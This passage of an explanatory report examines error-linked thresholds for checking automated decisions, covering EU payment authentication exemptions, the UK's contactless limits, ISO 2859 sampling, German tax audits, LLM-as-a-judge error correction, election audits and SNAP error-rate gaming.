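Even before the rise, the fraud rate on the exempt payments was one and a half times the limit, yet the provider complied. That rate then rose to 2.7 times its earlier level, while the pooled rate rose to only 1.6 times its earlier level. The provider could also have brought the pooled rate back to 0.06% by taking on a client with €333 million of fraud-free payments, without making any exempt payment safer.

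The last row assumes that customers start authenticating the formerly exempt payments and that fraud on them falls to the level of the rest. After one quarter at 0.04%, the provider can regain its band. But if it hasn't improved its risk scoring, its rate will return to 0.08%. The measured rate fell because the exemption stopped, and the regulator can't distinguish this from a real improvement using the pooled figure.

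Pooling still makes sense because a provider that has lost a band has no exempt payments in it. A rate based only on exempt payments would give the provider no way to earn the band back. A better design might require a low pooled rate and, while the exemption is in use, a low rate on exempt payments too. Providers already have the data, because the regulation requires them to record fraud at least quarterly, separately for authenticated payments and for each exemption.

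Late reports can also make a rate look too low. People may not notice a fraudulent payment until they read a statement, and EU law gives them up to 13 months to report it. If a provider's true rate is 0.07% but customers report a fifth of the fraud after it calculates the quarter's rate, it will get 0.056% and appear to comply. The article that defines the rate sets no waiting period for late reports.

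The rate also counts only one kind of error. A provider could lower its fraud rate by refusing more payments, including many honest ones. Similarly, an agency that loosened its reviews whenever it made few overpayments could reward a program for refusing eligible people.

The reference rates and euro amounts in this moving threshold are fixed. The euro amounts aren't indexed, so inflation erodes them. If better technology cuts fraud everywhere, a reference rate of 0.13% will no longer separate careful providers from careless ones. The regulation required the EBA to review the reference rates by March 2021, but the version in force in September 2023 still had the original rates and amounts and required no later review of either.

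### Evidence on results, and the new EU regulation

There is little public evidence on how well this rule works. The European Central Bank and the EBA reported in 2024 that card payments with strong authentication had lower fraud rates than those without it. This supports authentication, but it doesn't show whether the reference rates are right or whether losing a band makes providers improve. A fair test would follow providers just above and just below a reference rate. Providers must give regulators the necessary figures on request, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to publish them.

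The EU is about to replace the law behind the rule. On 29 October 2026, the Council, which represents national governments, voted 27 to none to adopt its position on a new Payment Services Regulation (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved the text on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably in late 2028.

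According to the lawyers Zammit and Savona, the new text keeps strong authentication and clarifies the exemptions, including the one based on risk analysis. New technical standards will set out the details on authentication, fraud statistics and the criteria for exemptions, so regulators will have an opportunity to revise the reference rates and euro amounts. Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, expect these standards 12 months after the text enters into force. Under the compromise text published by the Council of the EU (2026), the maximum fine for a company that breaches its duties on fraud prevention, including authentication, would be at least 10% of its annual turnover.

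The regulation also covers fraud that customer confirmation often can't stop, because a deceived customer may willingly confirm the payment. Under the new text, a bank would normally have to refund a consumer tricked by someone posing as that bank, unless it has good reason to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the consumer. Viewed as a reviewer, the customer has a high catch rate for stolen card numbers but a low one for convincing phone calls.

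### Britain removes its contactless limit

The UK kept the error-linked exemption for online payments after leaving the EU, but it has taken a different approach to contactless cards. Until March 2026, a customer could pay up to £100 by tapping a card, and had to authenticate after either £300 of contactless spending or five taps in a row, depending on which limit the bank chose. Linklaters' *FCA suggests relaxing contactless payment limits* explains that phone wallets could have higher limits because the phone checks a fingerprint or face.

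The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, removed all these limits from 19 March 2026. The FCA's *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025) instead let a provider skip authentication for any contactless payment that it identifies "as posing a low level of risk". Each provider can now set its own limit or have none.

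The FCA's *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025) gives the reasons. The Prime Minister had asked regulators to support economic growth, and the FCA thought firms should be able to respond to inflation, new technology and changes in how people pay. It also expected firms to stay careful because they must normally refund unauthorised payments.

Of the 155 public submissions, 84% opposed the change, and 78% of public respondents to an earlier paper had wanted to keep the existing rules. Respondents were mainly worried about fraud, and many wanted to set their own limits. People who answer a consultation aren't a representative sample, but consumer groups had similar concerns.

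The FCA replied that most objections depended on firms raising or removing their limits, which it thought unlikely in the short term. It delayed the change by three months and strengthened its guidance on vulnerable customers and personal limits. It also said that most large high-street banks already let customers set a limit, but fewer than 1% of eligible customers change it.

Neither side had much evidence. The FCA didn't estimate the costs and benefits, because it assumed that firms would leave their limits alone at first. The FCA's *Proposed contactless changes could increase convenience for consumers* (2025) cites an industry estimate that contactless fraud costs about 1.3p per £100 spent, compared with 6p for all unauthorised fraud. But the contactless estimate is for fraud under the £100 limit, so it can't show how much there would be under a higher one.

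Banks held off changing their limits when the cap ended, according to Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped*. Some firms had told the FCA that different limits at different banks would confuse customers and shops, and had asked for an industry forum to recommend a common figure. The £100 limit could therefore last for some time as a convention, though no regulation requires it.

The FCA's guidance advises providers to consider one error rate, their overall fraud rate for contactless payments, and warns that a significant increase could mean they are exempting payments that are not low-risk. But it doesn't define "significant", set a period over which to measure the rate or state what a provider must then do. The FCA will use firms' fraud reports to find those with high rates. This approach leaves the regulator more discretion than the European rule for online payments does. It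 can take account of circumstances that a formula would miss, though a provider whose fraud rate rises by 60% can't know whether that counts as a significant increase.

The approach relies more on liability than on measurement, which suits payments better than many other decisions. A bank that exempts too many risky payments usually has to refund the victims. A benefits agency that wrongly refuses a claim saves money unless the claimant appeals, so it has less financial reason to set itself a strict threshold.

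### The older factory method

Manufacturers have linked checking to error rates since the Second World War. The American military was buying huge quantities of munitions and couldn't test every shell, partly because firing a shell destroys it. Statisticians from Bell Telephone Laboratories helped the Army's Ordnance Department write sampling tables in 1942. These developed into a common military standard, first issued as MIL-STD-105 in 1950. The international standard ISO 2859 adopted its methods in 1974, and the Pentagon cancelled its own version in 1995.

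As in the factory sampling described earlier, inspectors judge each batch by the number of defective items in a random sample. The buyer and supplier agree on an *acceptance quality limit* (AQL), the worst average quality that the buyer regards as tolerable. The standard then defines three levels of inspection and the rules for switching between them. The 1999 edition of ISO 2859-1 has these rules:

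| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Inspectors reject two batches within five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Inspectors accept five batches in a row |
| Normal to reduced | Recent batches earn a switching score of at least 30, production is steady and the responsible authority agrees |
| Reduced to normal | Inspectors reject one batch, production becomes irregular or other conditions call for it |
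| Tightened to a complete stop | Inspectors reject a total of five batches while on tightened inspection |

Each good batch adds two or three points to the switching score, depending on the sampling plan, and a poor result resets the score to zero. A supplier therefore needs at least ten good batches in a row to reach 30. After a complete stop, inspection can resume only at the tightened level, and only once the supplier has taken steps to improve.

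For a batch of 2,000 items and an AQL of 1%, normal inspection uses a sample of 125 and accepts the batch if no more than three items are defective. Tightened inspection uses the same sample size but allows only two defective items. Reduced inspection uses a sample of only 50.

The switching rules separate a supplier with 1% defective items from one with 3% much better than the result for any one batch does. Normal inspection accepts about 96% of the first supplier's batches and 48% of the second's. The chance of two or more rejections in any five batches is about 1.3% for the first supplier and about 83% for the second. On tightened inspection, the chance that the next five batches all pass is about 50% for the first and about 0.15% for the second.

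The factory standard can tighten inspection after two bad batches but relaxes it only after five good ones. Under the European payment rule, a provider loses a band after two bad quarters but regains it after one good quarter. The factory approach makes more sense where a missed error does serious or permanent harm. The payment approach is easier to defend where providers refund most victims and unnecessary checks disrupt many honest purchases.

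### The parts of an error-linked threshold

Any rule of this kind needs a measured quantity, a period over which to measure it, a trigger, a delay that prevents constant switching, and a safe default. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how an agency that reviews benefit decisions could adapt these parts.

| Part | EU rule for card payments | ISO 2859-1 | Benefits agency |
|---|---|---|---|
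| Measured quantity | Fraud as a share of payment value | Rejected batches | Share of wrong decisions in a random audit sample |
| Window | 90 days | Up to five batches | One quarter |
| Trigger for more checks | Above the reference rate for two quarters | Two rejected batches | Above 2% for one quarter |
| Delay before fewer checks | One quarter at or below the same rate | Five accepted batches | Two quarters in a row at or below 1.5% |
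| Safe default | Authentication by the customer | Stop until the supplier improves | No refusal without a caseworker's approval |

The agency normally reviews a random 10% of decisions and raises this to 30% when the trigger is met. Suppose its measured error rates over seven quarters are 1.2%, 2.3%, 1.8%, 1.4%, 1.6%, 1.4% and 1.3%. It starts reviewing 30% after the second quarter and continues until the end of the seventh, when it has had two good quarters in a row. If it had used a single limit of 2% in both directions with no delay, it would have gone back to 10% after the third quarter, when the error rate was 1.8%, still well above the original 1.2%.

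The gap between 2% and 1.5% matters because measured rates vary by chance. With a single limit, an agency whose true error rate was close to that limit could switch back and forth every few months, having to retrain or redeploy staff each time. The European payment rule relies on its two-quarter delay instead of a gap. If a provider's rate has an even chance of exceeding the limit each quarter, independently of the previous quarter, the delay cuts the chance of a suspension in any given pair of quarters to one in four.

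A delay can also apply only when someone loosens a protection. Under the new EU regulation, customers could set their own spending limits, and an increase made by app or telephone would by default take effect after four hours. The Portugal Brief explains that this stops a fraudster who persuades someone to raise the limit from emptying the account at once. Customers could shorten or switch off the delay, but that change would also be delayed.

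The measured quantity should not depend on how many checks the organisation happens to do. Payment providers have an advantage here because victims report fraud whether or not anyone checked the payment. A wrongly refused claimant may never complain. If the agency counted only the errors that its ordinary reviews found, cutting reviews from 30% to 10% would reduce the count by two-thirds without a single decision getting better. It therefore needs an audit sample whose size stays the same when the review share changes. (How to turn such a sample into a reliable error rate is the subject of the next section.)

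The safe default has to apply when data is missing as well as when results are bad. A payment provider can't use the exemption unless it can show a low enough fraud rate. The agency could similarly require a caseworker to approve every refusal if the error rate exceeds 5%, or if staff haven't completed the quarter's audit within 60 days. Without that deadline, a manager could avoid the requirement by postponing the audit.

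This default works only if the agency has enough caseworkers. Otherwise, refusals will queue, and some eligible people will wait longer for a decision they can appeal. The agency could limit the queue by letting the program keep approving clear cases, but it would then need to measure wrong approvals separately and set a trigger for those too.

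## How should the error rate be measured to keep a threshold current?

An agency can't work out its program's overall error rate from only the cases that reviewers see. Suppose caseworkers review the riskiest tenth of a program's benefits decisions and nobody reviews the rest. A new version of the program lowers the error rate in that tenth from 5% to 2%, but raises it from 0.2% to 1% in the other nine-tenths. The caseworkers would report a 60% drop in the error rate, although the overall rate had risen from 0.68% to 1.1%.

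Social Security's targeted reviews also don't show how many errors occur in the cases they leave out. To measure those errors, an agency needs to audit a random sample of all its decisions, including those below the threshold for review. Most of these cases will be correct, so auditing them can look like a waste of skilled staff, but no other method shows how many errors the threshold lets through.

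### The German rule on random selection

German tax law requires such a sample. The rules on fully automated tax assessment took effect in January 2017 (Braun Binder, 2020, *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*). A risk management system flags returns that may contain errors or evasion, and an official checks them. The program can assess the rest without anyone reading them.

Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code sets four minimum requirements for these systems. The system must choose "a sufficient number of cases" at random for officials to examine in full (quoted from the Federal Ministry of Finance's English translation, *Fiscal Code of Germany*). Officials must review the cases that the system flags and be able to pick other cases themselves. The system must also be reviewed regularly to see whether it is meeting its objectives.

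The Code doesn't say how many cases are sufficient, who should carry out the regular reviews or what happens if a system fails one. It also forbids publishing details of the system if this could jeopardise consistent and lawful taxation. Keeping the selection rules secret makes sense because a tax evader could exploit them, but secrecy can also prevent outsiders from judging whether the sample is large enough.

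Auditors in one German state found that poor checking of the random sample was a bigger problem than its size. According to the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), the state's tax authority set the random share at 3% and cut it to 2%, the figure used in other states, from the 2018 tax year. The state makes more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so 2% is about 26,000 cases. The auditors examined 488 randomly selected assessments and found defects in 293 of them, or 60%. Officials had checked these cases no more thoroughly than cases where they only had to work through specific warnings, and had investigated the taxpayer's claims in only one case in five.

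The 60% figure includes cases where an official should have asked for evidence but the return may have been correct, so it isn't the program's error rate. The net tax lost was about €175,000, or some €360 per assessment. But the defects undermine any error rate calculated from the sample, because an unsupported claim counts as correct if nobody asks for the receipt. Federal and state working groups use these results to decide how to change the system nationwide.

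The tax authority replied that officials had processed most of these cases before it trained them to handle the random sample, and that results were already improving. The auditors still wanted written rules that would require officials to request the necessary documents, check small amounts as well as large ones, and record their reasoning, and would bar them from accepting a claim merely because it is plausible.

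### How many cases are enough?

An automated system may still make errors even if an audit finds none. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave surgeons a rule for estimating how high the rate could be. If a complication hasn't occurred in n operations, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. The rule works because a program with error rate p makes n correct decisions in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.1%, an agency therefore needs about 3,000 audited cases with no errors.

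A good program could easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the limit, a sample of 3,000 has only a 22% chance of containing no errors. An agency that wants to allow for one error needs about 4,750 cases. It has to choose between these plans before sampling starts, because adding cases whenever an error turns up gives the program extra chances to pass.

More often the agency wants to estimate a rate than to show that it is very low. The sample it needs is

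n = 1.96² × e × (1 − e) / d²,

where e is the expected error rate and d is the margin of error at 95% confidence. Estimating a rate of about 1% to within 0.25 percentage points takes about 6,100 cases. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

The formula doesn't include the total number of decisions, which has little effect on the margin of error unless the sample is a large share of them. Auditing a fixed percentage of decisions is therefore a poor way to set the sample size. If the true error rate is 1%, a council that audits a random 10% of its 5,000 annual decisions checks 500 cases and has a margin of about 0.8 points, almost as large as the rate itself. A national agency that audits a random 10% of 3,000,000 decisions has a margin of about 0.03 points, much smaller than it is likely to need.

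An error-linked threshold would also be unreliable if the audit were too small. The benefits agency in the previous section triples its reviews if its measured error rate exceeds 2%. If the true rate is 1.5% and the agency audits 1,000 cases a quarter, the measured rate will exceed 2% by chance in about 8% of quarters. If it audits 6,000 cases, this will happen in about 0.1% of quarters.

### Weighting the sample

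An agency can get a better estimate from the same number of cases if it divides its decisions into groups, called *strata*, and samples each one separately. Suppose 90% of its decisions are low-risk and 10% are high-risk. It finds 6 errors in an audit of 3,000 low-risk decisions and 50 errors in an audit of 1,000 high-risk ones.

| Stratum | Share of all decisions | Audited | Errors found | Error rate |
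|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low-risk | 90% | 3,000 | 6 | 0.2% |
| High-risk | 10% | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |

Pooling the two samples gives 56 errors in 4,000 cases, or 1.4%. This is about twice the true estimate, because high-risk decisions make up a quarter of the sample but only a tenth of the caseload. The correct method weights each stratum's rate by its share of all decisions:

0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.68%.

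The margin of error is about 0.20 points. A simple random sample would have needed about 6,700 cases to be as precise, so stratifying saves about 2,700 reviews.

The strata also show how well the threshold is placed. If the agency makes 1,000,000 decisions and caseworkers review only the high-risk ones, they see about 5,000 errors and never see the other 1,800. The share of all errors that fall in the reviewed cases, q in the formula for escaped errors, is therefore about 74%. But the 1,800 is a rough estimate based on only six errors, and the real number could plausibly be from about 660 to 3,900. An agency considering a higher cut-off should put more of its audit into the low-risk stratum to narrow this range.

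The weights have to come from the current caseload. If high-risk decisions grow from 10% to 20% of the total, the overall error rate rises to 1.16% even if the program is just as accurate within each stratum. An agency that kept last year's weights would still report 0.68%.

### Deciding which decisions are wrong

Auditors need to define an error before they can count errors. If a program refuses a claim because a payslip is missing, the refusal may be correct on the available evidence even though the claimant is eligible. The agency should record both whether each decision was correct on the evidence and whether it was correct given the claimant's real circumstances, because the first kind of error is a fault in the program, while the second may mean that the application form is confusing.

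For most administrative decisions, the best practical method is a blind second review. Two reviewers decide the case without seeing the program's answer or each other's, and a more senior person settles any disagreement. Hiding the program's answer protects against automation bias. But if both reviewers learned the rules from the same faulty manual, they will agree on the wrong answer and the senior person will never see the case.

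Later events, such as cancer diagnoses after breast screening or missed repayments on loans, can provide a more independent check. These outcomes take months or years to appear and are often available for only some decisions. A lender never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it can use repayment records to identify wrong approvals but not wrong refusals.

### Correcting for the auditors' own mistakes

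Auditors miss some errors and call some correct decisions wrong, so the earlier equation for the override rate applies to them too. If r is the share of audited decisions that they call wrong, c their catch rate and w the share of correct decisions that they call wrong, solving that equation for the true error rate gives

e = (r − w) / (c − w).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for AI graders, where c and w come from a separate set of cases with known answers.

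Suppose the auditors call 2.5% of decisions wrong and catch 80% of real errors. Let w be the share of correct decisions that they mark as wrong. If w is zero, the true error rate is 3.1%. If w is 1%, the true rate is 1.9%, and if w is 2%, it is 0.6%. When errors are rare, the result depends heavily on w because most of the decisions being audited are correct. Estimating a w of about 1% to within a quarter of a percentage point would take another 6,100 decisions that the agency knows to be correct.

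Removing the false alarms usually takes less work. If the auditors call 250 of 10,000 decisions wrong, a senior reviewer can examine those 250 and might confirm 152. If the auditors catch 80% of errors, dividing 152 by 0.8 gives 190 errors, or 1.9% of decisions. The agency can estimate the catch rate from seeded errors or from a second blind reading of some cases that the auditors passed.

The division matters because a second look at alleged errors can only reduce their number. The agency should also mix the 250 cases with others that the auditors passed, without telling the senior reviewer which are which. Otherwise, a reviewer under pressure to report good results would know which findings to overturn.

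### Adding cheap AI labels to a few human ones

An AI model could check every decision for a fraction of the cost of a human audit, but it also makes mistakes. Several recent methods use a small human sample to correct for these mistakes across a large number of AI verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the Rogan–Gladen formula, adds a confidence interval, and proposes a way to allocate the human labels to narrow that interval.

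*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares this correction with another method, PPI++, which starts from the human result and adjusts it:

estimate = h + λ × (A − a).

Here h is the error rate that people find in a small random sample, a is the rate that the AI model finds in the same sample, and A is the rate it finds in a much larger one. λ is the weight given to the AI verdicts, and it is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible.

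Suppose people check 2,000 random decisions and find 40 errors, or 2%. The AI model flags 34 of these errors but also flags 34 correct decisions, so it flags 3.4% of the sample. Across 100,000 decisions it flags 3%, which suggests that the smaller sample happened to contain more errors than usual. The best λ here is about 0.5, so the estimated error rate is 2% + 0.5 × (3% − 3.4%) = 1.8%.

The margin of error falls from 0.61 points with the human labels alone to 0.47 points, as if people had checked about 3,400 decisions instead of 2,000. The improvement is useful but modest because half of the decisions the model flags are false alarms, even though it catches 85% of errors and flags fewer than 2% of correct decisions. The agency could do better by stratifying its sample by whether the model flagged each decision. If people checked 1,000 flagged decisions and 1,000 unflagged ones, the margin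 would be about 0.35 points.

These methods fail if the human sample isn't random. If staff label only the cases that are quick to check, the AI model will appear more accurate than it is on the rest. The Rogan–Gladen correction also becomes unstable when c is close to w, which means the model is not much better than guessing. If c is 60% and w is 50%, a one-point error in r becomes a ten-point error in the estimate.

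Updating the program being checked can make the measured error rate wrong in a less obvious way. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that an organisation can in principle reuse a Rogan–Gladen correction for a different model, as long as the AI judge's accuracy stays the same. That assumption is risky after an upgrade that removes obvious errors and leaves subtle ones, because the judge will probably catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. PPI++ doesn't need this assumption, but it requires new human labels for each version. Neither method can correct for mistakes in the human labels, which both treat as the truth.

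### Watching for changes over time

Once an agency has a baseline, it needs to distinguish a real change from chance. A *control chart* plots each month's result and marks the range within which results should normally vary. If the agency audits 1,000 random decisions a month and its usual error rate is 1%, it expects about 10 errors, with a standard deviation of about 3. A common rule is to investigate any result more than three standard deviations above the average, which here means 20 errors or more.

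If nothing has changed, this rule causes a false alarm about once in 25 years. If the error rate doubles to 2%, there is about an even chance of an alarm in the first month. But if it rises only to 1.3%, an alarm takes two years on average. A *cumulative sum chart* is better at finding small, lasting changes. Each month, the agency might subtract 11.5 from the number of errors, add the result to a running total, reset the total to zero if it is negative, and investigate if it passes about 14. This would usually reveal a rise to 1.3% in under a year.

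Managers often use ordinary significance tests without allowing for how many they run. A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but testing a fresh sample every month raises the chance of at least one false alarm in a year to 46%. Testing the growing total of old and new cases raises the chance less, to about 14% after five tests and 19% after ten. An agency that tightened its threshold after each false alarm would keep reassigning staff for no reason.

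A *sequential test* allows people to check the results as often as they like. Suppose the agency wants to know whether its error rate is still 1% or has risen to 2%. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 2 for every wrong decision in the audit (0.02 ÷ 0.01), and by about 0.99 for every correct one (0.98 ÷ 0.99). It raises the alarm if the score reaches 20, which has at most a 5% chance of ever happening if the rate is still 1%. Five errors in the first 100 cases would bring the score to about 12, and six would bring it to about 25. If the rate is 2%, the alarm comes after about 800 cases on average.

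This test is slow to detect a rise in the error rate after a long good period, because the good period pushes the score close to zero. The agency can restart the score whenever it falls below 1, which turns the test into a kind of cumulative sum chart, but the test then loses its lifetime limit of 5% on false alarms. The agency should also start a new chart whenever it changes the program or recalibrates a cut-off, since the old baseline may no longer apply.

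### How election audits stopped using a fixed share

Election officials have faced the same choice between checking a fixed share and designing a sample to answer a specific question. Since 1965, California has required counties to hand-count the ballots from a random 1% of precincts and compare the results with the machine count. This human check on automated counting covers the same share of precincts whether the race is a landslide or a near tie.

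A *risk-limiting audit*, which the statistician Philip Stark introduced in 2008, instead depends on the margin of victory. Officials choose a *risk limit*, the largest acceptable chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result. In the most efficient version, they draw individual paper ballots at random and compare each with the machine's record of it.

Suppose 100,000 people voted and the reported winner leads by 2,000 votes, or 2%. A misread ballot can change the lead by at most two votes, so the result can be wrong only if the machine misread at least 1,000 ballots, or 1% of them. If it did, the chance that 230 randomly chosen ballots all match their records is at most 0.99^230, or just under 10%. So with a risk limit of 10%, officials can stop checking after 230 matching ballots.

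| Reported lead | Misread ballots needed to change the result | Matching ballots needed | Chance that 1,000 random ballots all match if the result is wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 10,000 | 22 | Almost none |
| 2% | 1,000 | 230 | 0.004% |
| 0.2% | 100 | About 2,300 | 37% |

A random 1% sample would be 1,000 ballots in every case, more than 40 times the number needed for the landslide but too few for the close race. California's count could do worse than the last column indicates, because it uses whole precincts and the misread ballots might all be in a few of them.

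Real audits need slightly larger samples to tolerate an occasional mismatch. If the ballots don't confirm the result, officials draw more and may eventually count every ballot by hand. Colorado held the first statewide audits of this kind in November 2017, and a 2018 California law allowed counties to use them instead of the 1% count.

An agency can adapt the idea by auditing more cases when its error rate is close to a limit. If the limit is 2% and the audit finds that 1.5% of decisions are wrong, about 1,600 cases are enough to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit. If the audit finds 1.9%, it takes about 50,000 cases, and the agency would probably do better to tighten its threshold than to audit that many.

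### How states lowered their own food-stamp error rates

SNAP, the food benefits programme, shows how a well-designed random sample can still produce a misleading error rate. Its audits measure decisions made by state agencies and their staff, so the lesson is about auditing, not software.

Each state reviews a random sample of its cases. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) says states review about 50,000 cases a year and that it re-reviews about half of them before calculating the official error rates. States used to receive bonuses for low rates and could be penalized for high ones. The USDA Office of Inspector General, the department's internal auditor, reported in 2015 that states had received over $220 million in bonuses since 2004 and almost $27 million in penalties. The national error rate reached a record low of 3.2% in fiscal year 2013.

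The auditors found practices that removed errors from the results in all eight states they visited. Consultants had taught state reviewers to examine cases with errors more closely than cases that looked correct, hoping to find something that would offset the error. In one case, reviewers found that a household had received $164 too much. A committee that included a consultant suggested averaging the household's child support over a longer period than usual and asking about childcare costs that nobody had reported. This cut the recorded error to $84.

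One state sent 53 cases with errors to such a committee in a year, and the committee reduced or removed the error in 16. The state's reported error rate fell from 3.45% to 2.91%, although its payments to households were no more accurate. In seven states that hired consultants, reported rates fell by an average of 55% from the year before to the year after, with Wisconsin's falling from 7.38% to 1.11%. USDA's Food and Nutrition Service objected that the auditors hadn't documented other possible causes. The auditors replied that they had found no evidence that better training or computer systems explained such sudden falls.

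The director of one state's programme told the auditors that bias was "an inevitable consequence of States competing against each other for bonus money". An expert panel had warned about this conflict of interest in 1987 and recommended that only the federal government do the reviews. The federal re-reviews didn't prevent the bias, and the auditors judged them inadequate.

USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates* reports that the department then examined all 53 state and territorial agencies and found data problems in 42, so it could not calculate a national rate for 2015. Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA* reports that eight states had claimed error rates of 1.16% or less in 2014. Seven had used the same consultants, and USDA found problems in all eight. An unusually low error rate should therefore prompt an inspection, just as a high one does.

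The department published no national rate for 2016 either. The next one, for 2017, was 6.3%, according to USDA (2018), compared with 3.66% in 2014. Much of the increase may reflect more honest measurement, but with two years missing and the earlier data unreliable, nobody can say how much. Southeast AgNET's *SNAP Error Rate Percentages Higher than Expected* (2026) reports that the rate had reached 10.62% by the 2025 fiscal year.

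The definition of an error has also changed. In January 2012, USDA raised the smallest error that counted towards the rate from $25 to $50. This lowered the reported rate without making payments more accurate. Congress later set the threshold at $37 and had it rise with food prices.

States will have much more to lose from an honest count when the cost-sharing rule for error rates of 6% or more starts in October 2027. APHSA, which represents state human services agencies, says that on the 2025 figures, ten states would avoid the first year of payments and 36 might have to pay. Another seven are entitled to a delay because their rates are above 13.33%. A state with an error rate of 13.4% could therefore be better off for a time than one with 13.3%. The federal government still relies on states to do the first review.

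### A specification for the audit

The following specification is for a benefits agency that makes 1,000,000 automated decisions a year. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| Sampling frame | Lists every decision in the quarter, including refusals and decisions that nobody reviewed, and draws cases from the list by computer |
| Strata | Audits 3,000 decisions below the review cut-off and 1,000 above it, and weights the results by current caseload |
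| Review | Has two people decide each case blind, and a third settle disagreements under written rules |
| Version log | Stores the version of the program, the cut-off and the source of the input data with every decision |
| Frequency | Reports every quarter, updates a cumulative sum chart every month and runs an extra audit after each update |
| Independence | Uses auditors who report to someone outside the benefits department and whose pay and budget don't depend on the result |
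| Publication | Publishes the error rate and margin for each stratum, the sample sizes, the definition of an error and any change to it |

The list of cases from which a sample is drawn needs as much care as the sample itself. The Code of Federal Regulations' *7 CFR Part 275 Subpart C* (2023) requires states to get federal approval for their SNAP sampling plans and to document how they build this list. States draw separate samples of active cases and of *negative* ones, such as refused applications. Only the active cases count towards the payment error rate, so a state could wrongly refuse many families and still report a low rate. The benefits agency should publish wrong refusals and wrong awards separately.

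It should also publish how many audits its staff could not finish. One SNAP consultant advised a state to consider dealing with an error by dropping the review, where the rules allowed it. If the true error rate is 0.68%, leaving out the most awkward 1% of cases could hide every error in the sample.

To keep reviewers independent, the ICO recommends setting out their reporting lines in their job descriptions and in the organisation's structure. It also expects organisations to report test results to senior management. Reporting to senior managers is too weak a check if they benefit from a low error rate. An outside auditor could re-review a random sample of a few hundred cases each year, including ones that the agency's auditors passed, and publish how often it disagreed with them.

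At $20 a review, two blind readings of 4,000 cases cost $160,000 a quarter, or $640,000 a year. The agency already spends $2 million a year reviewing the riskiest tenth of its decisions, so the audit adds about a third to its review budget. A small council could not afford this, but several councils that use the same version of a program could pool their samples to measure its accuracy. Each would need to weight the results by its own mix of cases and separately check a few hundred of its own decisions for local faults.

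## Should thresholds stay fixed, and who should be allowed to change them?

An agency that has measured its error rate still must decide whether to change its threshold, and someone needs the authority to change it. Some experts would keep the threshold fixed, while others would index it or adjust it based on measured performance. A more radical view is that governments should stop treating human review as their main safeguard.

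### Keeping the number fixed

Lawyers and economists have long debated a similar choice between rules and standards. A *rule* settles in advance what people must do, such as recheck 10% of slides. A *standard*, such as "meaningful human review", leaves a court or inspector to decide afterwards what was required. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. A rule usually costs more to create, because someone has to work out the right content beforehand. A standard costs more to use, because the people it covers and whoever judges them later all have to interpret it. People are also more likely to follow a rule if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

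By this reasoning, rules are better for situations that arise often. Suppose a rule on reviewing benefit decisions costs $500,000 to research and $2 per decision to apply, while a standard costs $50,000 to write and $5 per decision to apply. The rule becomes cheaper after 150,000 decisions. An agency that makes 1,000,000 decisions a year reaches that number in under two months, but one that makes 50,000 a year needs three years. If software updates make the rule obsolete every two years, the smaller agency is better off with the standard.

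Banking provides some evidence for simple numbers. *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), a Bank of England paper by Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros, points out that a dog can catch a frisbee by following a rule of thumb, without knowing any physics. It argues that complex rules cost too much to apply and rely on models that fit past data closely but predict badly. Kwak (2012) reports that in their test of large banks, a simple leverage ratio (capital divided by total assets) predicted which ones failed in the financial crisis, while ratios that adjusted for the riskiness of the assets did not. The result was different for small banks.

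This supports simple thresholds more than fixed ones. A leverage ratio divides one sum of money by another, so inflation hardly affects it. The $10,000 cash-reporting threshold is just as simple, but inflation has changed which transactions it covers.

Supporters also say a fixed number is cheap to enforce and hard to lobby away. But enforcing it still requires an inspector to visit. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, show that when a state fails to enforce a clear rule, firms learn that it lacks the capacity and that they can break the rule with little risk. They learn less when the state fails to enforce a vague standard, so some may keep complying out of caution. Lobbyists can also seek changes to the definitions instead of the number. The regulations still set a limit of 100 cervical slides a day, but a laboratory can now count some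 slides as half.

### Indexing it or reviewing it on a schedule

Travis Hill, then acting chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), argued for indexing thresholds in *Proposal to Update and Index Audit and Reporting Requirements* (2025). He was concerned that inflation kept bringing more institutions under rules with static thresholds. The thresholds for the FDIC's audit rules had not risen in decades, and small rural banks could struggle to find people with enough experience to sit on an audit committee. The final rule raised the main threshold from $500 million to $1 billion in assets, according to Crowe's *FDIC Final Rule Adjusts and Indexes Regulatory Thresholds*.

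Indexing also avoids a new argument each time prices rise. The FDIC's *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds* explains that the agency must normally invite public comment before it changes a threshold, and that only Congress can change one set by statute. Under the July 2025 proposal, the FDIC would publish later inflation updates without inviting comment again.

The FDIC received more than 100 comment letters, mostly from community banks and mostly in favour. Even some supporters worried that raising old thresholds would preserve arbitrary choices that nobody had re-examined. One commenter warned that many such adjustments together could weaken risk controls. Others said automatic changes would make it hard for a bank to predict whether it would exceed the threshold the following year.

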